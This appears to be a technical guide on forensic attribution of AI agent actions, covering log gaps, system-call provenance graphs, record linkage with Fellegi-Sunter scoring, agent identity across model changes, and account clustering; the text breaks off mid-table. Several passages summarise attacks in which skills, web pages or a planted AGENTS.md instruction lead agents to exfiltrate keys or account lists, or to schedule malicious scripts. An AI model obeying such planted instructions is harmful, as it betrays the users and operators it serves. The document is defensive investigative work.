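|---|---|
| The service logged the call, but the gateway didn't | The call bypassed the gateway, or the gateway failed |
| The gateway has no entries from anyone for that hour | Logging was off, or someone deleted the whole period |
| The last hash differs from a copy held elsewhere | Someone changed or removed entries |
| A transparency log has a receipt for a record nobody can find | The record existed, and someone lost or deleted it |
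| Everything before a certain date is gone | Routine deletion |
| Neither log has the call, and both reliably record calls of this kind | B probably didn't make the call |

Gaps in the records are easier to interpret with some preparation. The gateway can write an entry every minute even when nothing happens, so that a quiet hour looks different from an hour without logging. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording when attestation evidence was unavailable. A routine deletion should leave an entry with the date, the range of records deleted and the rule that required it.

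The wording of the finding should match the evidence so that someone else can check it. For example, an investigator could write "The gateway recorded 212 calls on Friday, none of them from B to this server, and B had no other route to it" instead of "B did not call the server on Friday."

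## Tracing an effect back through operating-system records

Sometimes the investigator starts with only the damage, such as a file with the wrong contents on a machine where an agent was running. The agent's logs may be missing or untrusted. But any change the agent made to the file had to go through the operating system, which can keep its own records.

A program makes a system call whenever it starts another program, opens a file or sends data over a network. Whole-system provenance turns a log of these calls into a graph. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and sockets (the endpoints of network connections). Each call adds an edge in the direction that influence could flow, so a read points from the file to the process and a write points from the process to the file. The result resembles a PROV graph, except that it comes from the kernel, the core of the operating system,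 and needs no help from the agent's developers. (An administrator could still alter it, so it needs the same protection as any other log.)

In an example from *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent follows a malicious skill's instruction to run a script called `sync_cache.sh`. The agent's own log contains only one command, which finished successfully, but the system calls show the script opening the user's private key and connecting to an outside host.

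### Backward tracking

King and Chen's BackTracker (2003) was the first well-known tool for following such a graph from the damage back to its sources. Suppose an agent started a script, `clean.py`, and `report.csv` turned out to be damaged at time 6. The five nodes in the full graph are a web connection, the agent, the script, `prices.csv` and `report.csv`. The tracker begins with only `report.csv` and reads the log from the latest event to the earliest. Whenever an event affected a node already included, the tracker adds the event's source.

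| Time | Event | Node affected | Already included? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Agent reads `report.csv` | Agent | No | Skip |
| 4 | `clean.py` reads `prices.csv` | `clean.py` | No | Skip |
| 3 | `clean.py` writes `report.csv` | `report.csv` | Yes | Add `clean.py` |
| 2 | Agent starts `clean.py` | `clean.py` | Yes | Add the agent |
| 1 | Agent reads from the web connection | Agent | Yes | Add the connection |

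The script read `prices.csv` only after it had written the report, so that file can't have affected the report. The remaining chain runs from the web connection through the agent and the script to the damage. It includes everything that could have affected the report, but not everything in it necessarily did. The chain would look the same whether the web page contained hostile instructions or a weather forecast.

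King and Chen left a machine exposed to attract attackers. BackTracker reduced the machine's log from 1.2 million events to 9,825, and filters then cut these to 28, partly by ignoring files that many sessions touch, such as the shell's command history. Filtering is risky because an ignored file may be the one the attacker used.

The chain can include only events in the log. *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026) points out that the apparent first event may be only the earliest one after logging began, and that an event on another machine may have triggered the process that seems to have started the chain.

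Events can also be missing from the middle of a record. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source recorders with bursts of 50,000 connections, files or new processes. The four that build graphs lost 90–100% of the events in most of these tests. The fifth, eAudit, lost none, but it produces a raw stream of calls, and the graph has to be built afterwards. An agent may well strain a recorder less than these tests did, but an investigator should still find out how many events the recorder dropped before treating a missing edge as evidence that nothing happened. The log should also include the result of each call, because the kernel may have refused it.

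### Dependency explosion

BackTracker treats each process as one node, so its graph links anything a process writes to everything the process read earlier, as a possible cause. That is tolerable for a script that runs for a second, but an agent runtime may stay open for weeks, and everything it read in that time would count as a possible cause of its latest write.

Suppose a runtime is one process that handles 50 tasks, each with four inputs and one output. If it reads all 200 inputs before it writes anything, coarse tracking gives $200 \times 50 = 10{,}000$ possible links. If it finishes each task before starting the next, the order of events rules out about half of them:

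$$4 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 5{,}100$$

The last output still has 200 possible sources. If the investigator can divide the process into its 50 tasks, each output has only four, which leaves $50 \times 4 = 200$ links in total.

This growth in possible links is called dependency explosion. In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu describe a case in which a user clicked a link in a phishing email and the browser downloaded a malicious program. The browser had been open for some time, and the graph linked the program to 225 network connections, only one of which was malicious. Choosing the connection closest in time would have implicated Google, because the browser hands file writes to a separate thread that may carry them out later, and 21 harmless connections were active in between. An investigator could easily make the same mistake with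 a runtime that works on several tasks at once.

### Remedies and their costs

Lee and colleagues' solution, BEEP, divides a process into units of work. They noticed that long-running programs spend most of their time in loops, with each pass handling one request or event. They found this structure in all 94 programs they examined. BEEP locates the loops in the compiled program and adds a marker to the log at each pass. It also records when one pass leaves data in memory for another, because otherwise dividing the process would hide real links between passes.

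In the phishing case, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23. For 100 files chosen at random from a day of ordinary use, its graphs were 13.5 times smaller on average. It slowed programs by less than 1.4% and enlarged the logs by about 12%. Preparation takes more effort, because someone has to modify each program and put it through training runs that are 10 to 200 times slower than normal. If the training never uses the route by which one unit passes work to another, BEEP will probably miss that link. *MPI* needs no training and produces cleaner graphs than BEEP with lower overhead, but someone who understands the code has to annotate the program's tasks.

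In an agent runtime, each user request or model call is an obvious unit for this approach, but the units often share a context, the text that the model receives on each call. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) point out in *HANSARD* that every token in a shared context could be a cause of every later action. The figure of 200 links is therefore right only if each task starts with a fresh context. If all 50 tasks belong to one long conversation, the count returns to 5,100, and this time the extra links may be real.

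Another remedy keeps the whole graph but ranks its parts. SLEUTH tags data according to how trustworthy its source is and how confidential it is, and passes the tags along the edges. It then uses policies to pick out suspicious activity and extracts a smaller graph around it. HOLMES, a later system, matches activity to the stages of a typical intrusion and scores the combination. Neither approach requires changes to the programs, but both depend on someone's judgement of what is suspicious. A tag for untrusted web content would soon cover almost everything that a web-browsing agent wrote. A low score doesn't show that an event was irrelevant, and an agent's honest mistake may not resemble an intrusion.

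*Minos* (2026) uses four specialised language-model agents to assess events while tracking backwards. In tests on 14 attack scenarios, they produced smaller and more faithful reconstructions than earlier methods. An investigator using this method has to check the models' reasoning as well as the graph.

### Joining system calls to model calls

In an ordinary system graph, an agent's decision looks like network traffic. The runtime sends encrypted data to the model's provider, receives encrypted data back and starts a program. If every agent on the machine uses the same provider, backward tracking leads to that provider regardless of which agent acted or why.

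Several recent tools add more detail with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. AgentSight, by Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, also attaches to the library that encrypts the runtime's traffic, so it can read prompts and replies as plain text. It links a reply to later system calls using three clues:

- The process that made the call descends from the agent.
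- The call came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, address or command from the reply appears in the call.

A second language model then looks for anything suspicious in the combined record. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, and AgentSight connected the page to the transfer.

The first two clues fail when the action comes later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a malicious script, schedules it to run every hour and exits. The system's scheduler, which doesn't descend from the agent, runs the script long after the time window has closed. To trace such actions, AgentLoupe labels each chain of work that begins with a model call. A process passes its label to the files it writes, and a file passes the label to any process that later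 opens it. In a test, this connected the scheduled script to the conversation that produced it. An independent new prompt gets a new label with a pointer to the old one, which serves much the same purpose as BEEP's units.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) passes a similar mark between processes and files but ignores prompts. When a marked process exits, its parent also gets the mark. This keeps short-lived helper programs connected to the agent, but it can create false links because the parent may never have used the helper's output.

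AgentSpy takes a simpler approach. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and summarises the commands, files and hosts involved in the run, without linking them to particular model calls.

| System | What it connects | Overhead | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Model replies and system calls | 0.4–4.9% | Three case studies, no error rate |
| AgentLoupe | Model calls and later actions, including through files | 4.5–8.0% | Two case studies, no error rate |
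| Agent-Warden | Processes and files | 0.2–3.5% | Rebuilt the expected chain in all 120 runs of one scenario |
| AgentSpy | A whole run and the resources it used | No significant slowdown found | Detected 14 of 18 attacks that the agent carried out, with no false alarms in 32 other runs |

None of these results measures how often a tool links an action to the wrong model call. Agent-Warden's runs all contained the chain that Cui and colleagues expected, which shows that it works repeatably but not how often it reports a false link. AgentSpy's figures measure how well it detects attacks. Four times, it missed an attack that changed the Git settings inside a folder where the agent was allowed to write. Its overhead result is also weak, because the agent's running time varied so much that the test could have detected only a large slowdown.

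*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that evaluates a complete provenance chain. Anyone who needs an error rate for a particular system will probably have to run known tasks on a copy of it and count the wrong links.

### Reasons and remote actions

System records show what a process did, but not why. Bao and colleagues note that whether adding an entry to the scheduler's file is benign or malicious depends on the request behind it. Captured prompts help, but they show only what the model received.

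Sardianos and colleagues observe that agents influence each other through natural language, which the kernel can't follow. If agents A and B are two conversations inside one runtime process, A could persuade B to delete a file without any system call passing between them, so the influence would leave no edge in the graph. The graph would correctly show the runtime deleting the file but wouldn't identify the agent. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that records the steps from a model call through a tool to a system call. The paper makes no claim about causation through meaning, and the runtime lists the evidence missing from each chain, a practice other systems would do well to copy.

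If an agent cancels an order on a website, the order changes on a remote computer. The local kernel records data leaving through an encrypted connection, and it might record much the same thing if the agent had only looked at the order. A tool like AgentLoupe can recover the request if somebody installed it beforehand and the program uses an encryption library it supports. Otherwise the investigator has to compare the time and address of the connection with the website's log. When the agent runs on its vendor's cloud computer, as OpenAI's Dots do, the vendor will normally hold the system records too.

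### Signs that the graph attributes too much

Investigators can check a suspicious connection by also tracing back from harmless outputs. Suppose the graph connects a damaged report to a suspicious web page. The investigator can pick ten undisputed outputs that the same runtime wrote at around the same time and trace each one back. If all ten lead back to the page, its connection to the report is very weak evidence. This check would immediately expose the problem in the worst version of the earlier example, where every output leads back to all 200 inputs. If only the report leads back to the page, the connection is stronger evidence.

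It also helps to look for the edge that the chain depends on. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, an attacker edited the shell's command history, a file that every new shell reads. Forward tracking from the attack marked 348 processes and 512 files as affected in the ordinary graph. BEEP, which separated reading the history from running later commands, marked four processes and one file. A chain that depends on a file of this kind, or on a rule like Agent-Warden's exit rule, needs other evidence to support it.

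For agents, the equivalent files include saved memories and standing instructions. Filtering them all out would be a mistake. In Bao and colleagues' second test, one session planted an instruction in `AGENTS.md`, a file of guidance for coding agents, and a later session read the file and ran the planted command. The graph looks the same whether the file was harmless or poisoned. To tell which it was, the investigator needs to get the version that the later session read and check it for the instruction.

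## Matching records that name the same actor differently

A graph of system calls often ends at an encrypted connection. The service at the other end keeps its own log, but without the process number the graph relies on, so the investigator has to work out which log entries belong to the same actor. This is entity resolution, the task of deciding which records in different sources refer to the same real thing. Statisticians developed its main methods to match people across population and health files.

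Here is how one copy of agent B might appear in four logs:

| Log | Name it contains | What the name refers to | Record that could link it to the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service's audit log | `svc-agents` | An account that several agents share | The token server's list of requests |
| Container platform | `worker-7f9c` | A container that ran for 11 minutes | The start-up record for that container |
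| Model provider's usage log | An API key ending in `3Kd` | Whoever holds the key | The list of keys issued |
| Network log | `10.0.4.17` | An address that the next container may reuse | The log of address assignments |

The investigator should first look for the records in the last column. If the platform recorded which container held 10.0.4.17 at each moment, the investigator doesn't need to estimate which one did. The methods below are for cases where those records are missing or incomplete.

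### Standardising and blocking

Fields have to be in the same form before anyone can compare them. That means converting times to one time zone, reducing `SVC-AGENTS` and `svc-agents@example.com` to one spelling, and replacing a network address with the machine that held it at the time. This can take a lot of work. For example, the five kinds of security log in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) have between 7 and 496 different line formats each. The original values are worth keeping because standardising can merge two different accounts.

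*CSTS* (2026), a proposed common format for security data, would give every machine, account and service a permanent identifier and record where each mapping came from. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides some evidence that such mappings are useful, from a simulation of a large company with 35 log sources. Without the inventory that links devices to their owners, a person's laptop and account became two actors with half the evidence each. False alarms in one detection system rose from 31 to 51 a day, although it caught about as many attacks. Canale calls the simulation's positive results best cases, since nearly every identity table was available. On a real log with one source and no such tables, the same methods found the attackers only once within a limit of ten false alarms a day.

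The next step, blocking, reduces the number of comparisons. Two logs with 100,000 entries each form ten billion possible pairs, so we compare only pairs that share something, such as an access key or the hour of the entry. We treat every other pair as a non-match without comparing it, and no later step can recover it.

In *Entity Resolution in Practice*, Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) at Walmart found that one search method retrieved 97.7% of the true pairs in a benchmark of five million records. Combining several searches, including one for exact identifiers, raised this to 98.1%. Retrieval could be much worse for agent logs if the field used for blocking changes over time. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes, but doesn't implement, comparing cloud sessions only if they are close enough in time and share a principal or an access key. If an agent changed both between sessions, those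 sessions would never be compared. It is safer to block in several ways and compare any pair that at least one of them keeps.

### The Fellegi–Sunter model

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) is the source of the standard way to score a pair of records. Each field has a probability $m$ of agreeing when the two records refer to the same actor, and a probability $u$ of agreeing when they don't. If the field agrees, it adds $\log_2(m/u)$ to the score. If it disagrees, it adds $\log_2\frac{1-m}{1-u}$, which is normally negative. A missing field adds nothing. Each point doubles the odds of a match.

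Suppose the gateway's log names the agent behind a call, but the service's audit log doesn't. An investigator wants to know whether a particular audit entry records the same call. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Field | $m$ | $u$ | $m/u$ | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same account | 0.99 | 0.20 | 4.95 | +2.31 | −6.32 |
| Same resource | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.89 | −4.32 |
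| Times within two seconds | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.49 | −3.31 |

The account is weak evidence because a fifth of unrelated entries use it too. If all three fields agree, the score is 18.69, which looks impressive until we consider the prior. The audit log has 50,000 entries and only one of them is the right one, so the odds start at 1 to 49,999:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \frac{1}{49{,}999} \times 4.95 \times 950 \times 90 \approx 8.5$$

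That is a probability of about 89%, and counting the expected matches gives the same figure. The right entry agrees on all three fields with probability $0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.85$. The expected number of wrong entries that agree on all three is $49{,}999 \times 0.20 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.1$. The right entry therefore accounts for $0.85 / (0.85 + 0.1)$, or about 89%, of the expected matches.

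Now suppose several agents are working on that resource, so its $u$ is 0.20. About 20 wrong entries will agree on everything, and the probability falls to about 4%, even though the two records look the same as before. A single $u$ for the whole field can therefore mislead. Fellegi and Sunter give agreement on a rare surname more weight than agreement on a common one, and agreement on a file that nobody else opens should likewise count for more than agreement on the main customer database.

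Blocking changes the prior, and $u$ has to change with it. Suppose a block keeps the 5,000 entries closest in time, including the right one. The prior rises to 1 in 5,000, but about 500 of those entries are still within two seconds, so $u$ for time rises to 0.10 and the posterior is still 89%. Keeping the old $u$ would count the timing twice and give 99%.

### Setting the thresholds

Fellegi and Sunter use two thresholds to classify pairs of records. Pairs that score above the upper threshold are links, pairs that score below the lower one are non-links, and a person reviews the "possible links" in between. They proved that, for given rates of false links and missed links, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to review.

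Their proof doesn't use a prior, because each error rate applies to pairs whose true status is already given, but an investigator needs one. In the first version of the example, only two in a million non-matching pairs agree on all three fields, but each call has 49,999 non-matching pairs, so there is one false match for every ten calls. Statistics Canada has restated the rule as a probability compared with an error tolerance, which is more useful here. If the investigator links at 99% and rejects below 1%, the pairs at 89% and 4% both go to review.

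The model also scores each pair separately. If two audit entries agree with the call on all three fields, both get 89%, even though at most one can be right, so neither can be more than 50% likely on this evidence. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) describes Jaro's 1989 adjustment, which allows each record only one partner. This adjustment would be wrong where a proxy retries calls, because one gateway entry could then have two true partners.

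### How matching fails

Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, both among matching pairs and among non-matching ones. Suppose only `svc-agents` can open the resource. Every entry for that resource will then have that account, so the account adds no information, and the true probability is about 63% instead of 89%. This problem shows up when someone checks the pairs scored at 89% and finds that far fewer than 89% are right. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage tolerates such violations quite well if the files contain enough identifying information, but three fields probably aren't enough.

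| Failure | Usual error | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One clock is wrong | Splitting | Time gaps between known pairs cluster around, say, five seconds instead of zero |
| Another agent gets an old credential | Over-merging | One actor suddenly changes its address and type of work |
| An agent gets a new credential | Splitting | One actor stops just as a similar one starts |
| Containers live for minutes | Splitting, or over-merging if addresses pass to new containers | Many actors have only a few events each, or one address has several container names |
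| Many agents share an address | Over-merging | One actor does more at once than a single copy could |

If a clock were five seconds fast, the time field would disagree instead of agree, and the 89% would become about 1%. If some calls have a request number in both logs, the investigator can use them to measure the offset and correct for it. Widening the window would also catch the true pairs, but it would raise $u$. Mishra and Sharad's experiment showed how much time windows leave undecided when matching relies mostly on them.

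A link between an agent and a credential or address needs a start and end time. For example, "10.0.4.17 was worker-7f9c from 10:02 to 10:13" can be correct, but without the times it is likely to be false for most of the week. An address that many agents share should get a high $u$, so that a match on it adds very little. Similarly, Canale limits the effect of shared entities by not letting suspicion spread through any that have more than 150 neighbours.

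Two identifiers on the same log line also don't necessarily refer to the same actor, since a line might contain an agent, a file and a host. In the systems that *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (2026) examined, log lines contained between 2.57 and 4.37 identifiers on average, and linking every pair that appeared together produced up to 68% of all possible links.

### Forming groups

Once the pairs have scores, the simplest way to form groups is to chain the matches. If record 1 matches record 2 and record 2 matches record 3, all three go in one group. This can merge different agents when a record contains little information. Suppose record 1 names agent B and the account `svc-agents`, record 3 names agent C and the same account, and record 2 names only the account. Nothing in record 2 contradicts either of the others, so both links look reasonable, and chaining merges B with C although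 nobody compared records 1 and 3.

Pairwise precision and recall measure the damage. Take every pair of records that the method put in the same group, and every pair that truly belongs to the same actor:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correctly grouped pairs}}{\text{all grouped pairs}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correctly grouped pairs}}{\text{all true pairs}}$$

Merging different actors' records lowers precision, while splitting one actor's records lowers recall. If actors B and C have ten records each, there are 90 true pairs. One bad link that merges all 20 records creates 190 grouped pairs, so precision falls to 47% while recall is 100%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

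Pavani and colleagues compared chaining with two other methods. The first is a cautious method that attaches each record only to its best match. The second, "verified merge", starts from the cautious groups. Before joining two groups, it takes up to three typical records from each and compares every record from one group with every record from the other. A single contradiction or low score stops the merge. The table gives the F1 scores for four of their six benchmarks.

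| Benchmark | Cautious | Chained | Verified merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications (Cora) | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Place names | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| Music, 200,000 records | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| Five million records | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

Chaining helped a lot on Cora, where the cautious method had split true groups into fragments, but it made results much worse on the two largest benchmarks. Pavani and colleagues conclude that chaining is safe when precision is already above 0.9, but in their own results for place names, chaining reduced precision from 0.994 to 0.720. Verified merge seems the better default for attribution, though the music benchmark shows that it can't make up for a poor matcher.

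Adding hard rules is useful. For example, two records with different instance numbers for the same moment should never match, whatever their total score. Rules of this kind raised the share of records in the correct group from 53.1% to 84.4% on a restaurant benchmark.

### Where labelled pairs come from

Measuring precision and recall requires pairs whose true status we know. They also provide $m$ and $u$, which are just the shares of matching and non-matching pairs in which a field agrees. (It is possible to estimate both without labels, but the estimates depend on the independence assumption.)

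One good source of known matches is a reliable identifier that the investigator hides from the matcher. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with French suppliers' company registration numbers in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*. For agents, a request or delegation number that appears in both logs could serve the same purpose. However, calls with such a number may come from better-maintained systems and so be easier to match than the calls the investigator needs to attribute. The operator can also run known tasks on a copy of the system and label the resulting log entries.

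Otherwise people have to judge the pairs. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who compare two sanctions records side by side and look up public sources when they are unsure. These analysts see only pairs that blocking selected, so some of the sample has to come from outside the blocks to show what blocking missed.

No public security dataset has complete labels for which user, application or activity each event belongs to, according to *Reproducibility in Event-Log Research* (2026). Published accuracy figures therefore come mostly from data on companies, publications and the like, and can't be taken as error rates for agent logs.

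### Language models as matchers

Language models are very good at comparing two reasonably complete records. On samples from Smith and colleagues' 755,540 labelled pairs, the rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had been using scored an F1 of 91.3%, and the best-scoring language model, GPT-4o, reached 99.0%. The rule-based matcher had given a match score of 0.98 to two men on a Pakistani list who shared a name but had different fathers and identity numbers.

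That 99% score wouldn't carry over to logs. About 77% of the test pairs were true matches, so a program that always answered "match" would have scored 87%. GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 4% of the non-matching pairs. At that rate, if a call had 100 candidate entries and only one was right, GPT-4o would accept about four wrong entries along with the right one, for a precision of roughly 20%. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar effect. Its own test gave an F1 of 0.948, compared with 0.849 in earlier work, probably because the earlier test had a much larger share of non-matches.

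Han and colleagues found that models accept more false matches when they see more records of a company, a problem that tests on separate pairs can't reveal. They showed models some records of one company and asked whether a new record belonged to it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5% of records from similarly named companies when it saw one record of the company, and 24.5% when it saw sixteen. In six open models, the rate rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. The models also accepted many more true matches, so they had mostly become less strict rather than better at telling companies apart.

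One wrong match makes others more likely. With four correct records in the group, Qwen2.5-32B accepted another company's record 30.8% of the time. When the researchers replaced one of the four with a different record from that other company, the rate rose to 55.1%. An investigator who builds a file on agent B this way could gradually add agent C's records to it by mistake.

The models didn't become less strict as groups got larger on Czech and Bulgarian records, where one full address was enough to identify a company. The problem is therefore most likely to occur in logs that contain only shared accounts and common resources, which is also where people will be most tempted to ask a model. Setting the acceptance threshold on labelled data raised recall in five of the six open models by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 over comparing with a single record, with no detectable loss of precision.

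Cost is another reason to use language models sparingly. Pavani and colleagues paid about $450 per million pairs, so comparing all ten billion pairs from the earlier example would cost $4.5 million. *CortexCTI* (2026), a system for organising reports about cyberattacks, uses fixed rules for most names and a model only for the rest. It instructs the model to keep similar names apart unless there is evidence that they are aliases, which is a sensible policy for agents too.

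### When the agent itself changes

Matching records this way assumes that we know what counts as the same agent. Suppose agent B's operator gives it a new model on 1 December and new instructions and tools on 3 December. Whether sessions from November and from 4 December belong to the same agent depends on how we define an agent, and that definition changes which pairs of records count as matches.

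Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent by its installed identity, its memory and its "body", which includes its code, prompts and tools. They treat the model and the computer as replaceable.

| Change | Result under Zhao and Zhao's definition |
|---|---|
| Restart | Same agent |
| New model or host | Same agent, if its identity, memory and body carry over under proper authority |
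| New prompts or tools | Same agent with a new version of its body |
| Two copies running at once | Shared history, but the copies need coordination if only one is to have authority |
| Independently governed copy | New agent |

The fourth row shows why a permanent identifier isn't enough, since both copies would have the same one.

In mdproctor's developer note *mdp11 trust without memory*, an agent's name includes its model family, as in `claude:tarkus-reviewer@v1`, so moving it to another company's model would create a new agent. The agent keeps its name after small changes to its prompt but gets a new version number if its role changes completely.

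Some evidence suggests that changing an agent's model changes its behaviour. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same persona and memories and pressed them to break workplace rules, in 5,760 runs. With the standard persona, Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of its runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Switching to or from Gemma made a small but statistically significant difference, while switching between GLM and DeepSeek made no significant difference. Every agent had said beforehand that it was strongly committed to the rules, so asking it would not have revealed the change. The GLM and DeepSeek result also means that steady behaviour is poor evidence that the model stayed the same.

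No single definition of "the same agent" suits every purpose, so it is more practical to log each level of name separately, from the model down to the session, with the dates when it applied. *AGTP-IDENTIFIERS* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, also keeps agent and session identifiers apart and links them to a log of events such as suspension and revocation. An investigator can then group the records to suit the question. The sessions before and after the changes can count as one agent when the question is whose agent deleted a file on 4 December, but they should count as two when the question is whether a safety test from November still applies. Whether several agents or accounts have the same operator is a separate question.

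The dates also prevent a scoring error. A different model name normally counts against a match, but given B's history, we would expect the name to differ between a session from 30 November and one from 2 December, so the difference shouldn't lower the score.

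## Grouping accounts and sessions under one operator

An operator who opens 500 accounts with a model provider can give each one a different name, email address and key, so these details won't link the accounts. Investigators look instead for things that are harder to vary, such as the card used to pay for them.

### Linking accounts by rare traits

The general rule is to link two accounts if they share a sufficiently rare trait, and then to treat each connected set of accounts as one operator. If $T_i$ is the set of traits of account $i$, and $n_t$ is the number of accounts with trait $t$, the rule links accounts $i$ and $j$ when

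$$n_t \le k \quad \text{for some } t \in T_i \cap T_j$$

The investigator chooses the cut-off $k$. The grouping rule chains accounts together, as described in the previous section, so two accounts with nothing in common can end up in the same group. The same rule can group sessions.

The rule assumes that only one operator is behind each rare trait. Every trait that investigators commonly use has exceptions:

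| Trait | Why one operator's accounts share it | Why different operators' accounts might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | One budget pays for them all | A reseller pays, or several people use the same stolen card |
| Network address | The requests leave from the same machines | They use the same proxy or office network |
| Timing | One program spreads work across the accounts | The software has a default schedule |
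| Request metadata (data sent along with the prompt, such as the client's version) | They run the same private program | They run the same public program |
| Prompt template | One script writes the prompts | The template is public |

### Bitcoin addresses as a test case

The best measurements of this kind of rule come from Bitcoin, where every transaction is public. A user can have any number of addresses, each with its own private key. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins*, Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013) tried to work out which of about 12.1 million addresses had the same controller.

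The first step was to apply the common-input rule, which assigns all the addresses a transaction spends from to the same user, because the transaction needs a signature for each one. This produced about 5.6 million clusters. Some covered only part of a user's addresses, since 20 of them belonged to Mt. Gox, a large exchange.

The change-address rule links more addresses to the payer. Bitcoin users must spend a received payment whole, like a banknote, and the excess comes back to them at a "change" address, which wallet software often creates for the purpose. Suppose someone with 10 bitcoins pays a shop 3. If the shop's address has appeared before and the one receiving the other 7 has not, the rule assigns the new address to the payer. The rule does not apply if both addresses are new, or if the transaction creates coins or returns change to an address it spent from.

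The rule goes wrong if the payer reuses an old change address and the shop uses a new one, because it then assigns the shop's address to the payer. Meiklejohn and colleagues had little ground truth, so they counted an error whenever a supposed one-time address later received more money. They then made the rule more cautious in steps:

| Version of the rule | Estimated false positives |
|---|---|
| Original | 13% |
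| Ignores later payouts from Satoshi Dice, a gambling site | 1% |
| Also waits a day before labelling an address | 0.28% |
| Also waits a week | 0.17% |

Even the most cautious of these versions produced a cluster of 1.6 million addresses that contained Mt. Gox, the payment company BitPay and the drug market Silk Road, among others. The true error rate was probably higher than 0.17%, because a wrongly labelled address that nobody used again wouldn't count as an error. But even 0.17% is enough to cause trouble. If errors are independent, a group held together by 1,000 links contains at least one false link with probability

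$$1 - (1 - 0.0017)^{1000} \approx 82\%$$

and one false link can be enough to join two operators.

Meiklejohn and colleagues inspected the links behind the giant cluster by hand and found that many came from reused change addresses. They stopped identifying change addresses in transactions with those patterns and manually removed a handful of other errors, which cut the number of change addresses from more than 4 million to about 3.5 million. They had also labelled 1,070 addresses themselves, mostly by depositing money with services or buying things from them. Spreading these labels through the clusters named over 1.8 million addresses, but with this method a single false link can attach a name to thousands of addresses that belong to someone else.

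They considered the common-input rule "quite safe" because different users would have to reveal their private keys to each other to combine their inputs. In fact, several people can build one transaction together, with each signing only for their own address. People use these transactions, called CoinJoins, for privacy. If five strangers make one, the rule merges all their clusters. CoinJoins often pay several people exactly the same amount, so an investigator can recognise and exclude many of them, though this also loses some true links.

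Researchers later got better data. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) built a set of transactions with known change addresses, used it to predict change addresses with few false positives, and looked for ways to detect and prevent the collapse of many clusters into one. According to Bitcoin Magazine, some earlier researchers had interviewed users or run simulations, and had little information about users' countermeasures.

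### From Bitcoin to agents

The common-input rule relies on how Bitcoin works, whereas the change-address rule relies on habits, which people can change. Most traits of agent accounts are more like habits. Even a shared credential is weaker evidence than a signature, because thieves use other people's credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access to models, open accounts with stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. An investigator who linked accounts by a stolen key would group the victim with the thief.

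Meiklejohn and colleagues also distinguish controlling an address from owning the money in it. A wallet service controls the addresses it generates, but its customers own the funds. Similarly, if a reseller of model access opened the accounts, clustering may correctly link them all to the reseller without identifying who chose the requests. Anthropic found one account that was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. In such a case, the investigator has to divide the account's sessions between operators, which rules for joining accounts cannot do.

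The labelling method carries over better. A model provider could buy access from a reseller, send a recognisable request and see which account it arrives through. That would be strong evidence that the account belongs to the reseller's network.

If an agent has its own Bitcoin wallet, the common-input rule applies directly, but it identifies whoever holds the keys, so a company that holds keys for thousands of customers' agents might appear as one operator. An operator who gives each agent a separate wallet and never spends from two together will appear as several. Neither rule works for ordinary payments on Ethereum, where each account has a balance and a payment has one sender and returns no change.

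### Anthropic's attribution of 24,000 accounts

One large public example of a model provider grouping accounts is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from 23 February 2026. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. The laboratories were allegedly collecting material for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so they would have needed an indirect route.

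Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It helps to separate evidence that accounts shared an operator from evidence of who that operator was.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that the accounts worked together | Evidence that identified the laboratory |
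|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | No specific evidence given for the hundreds of accounts involved | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public plans |

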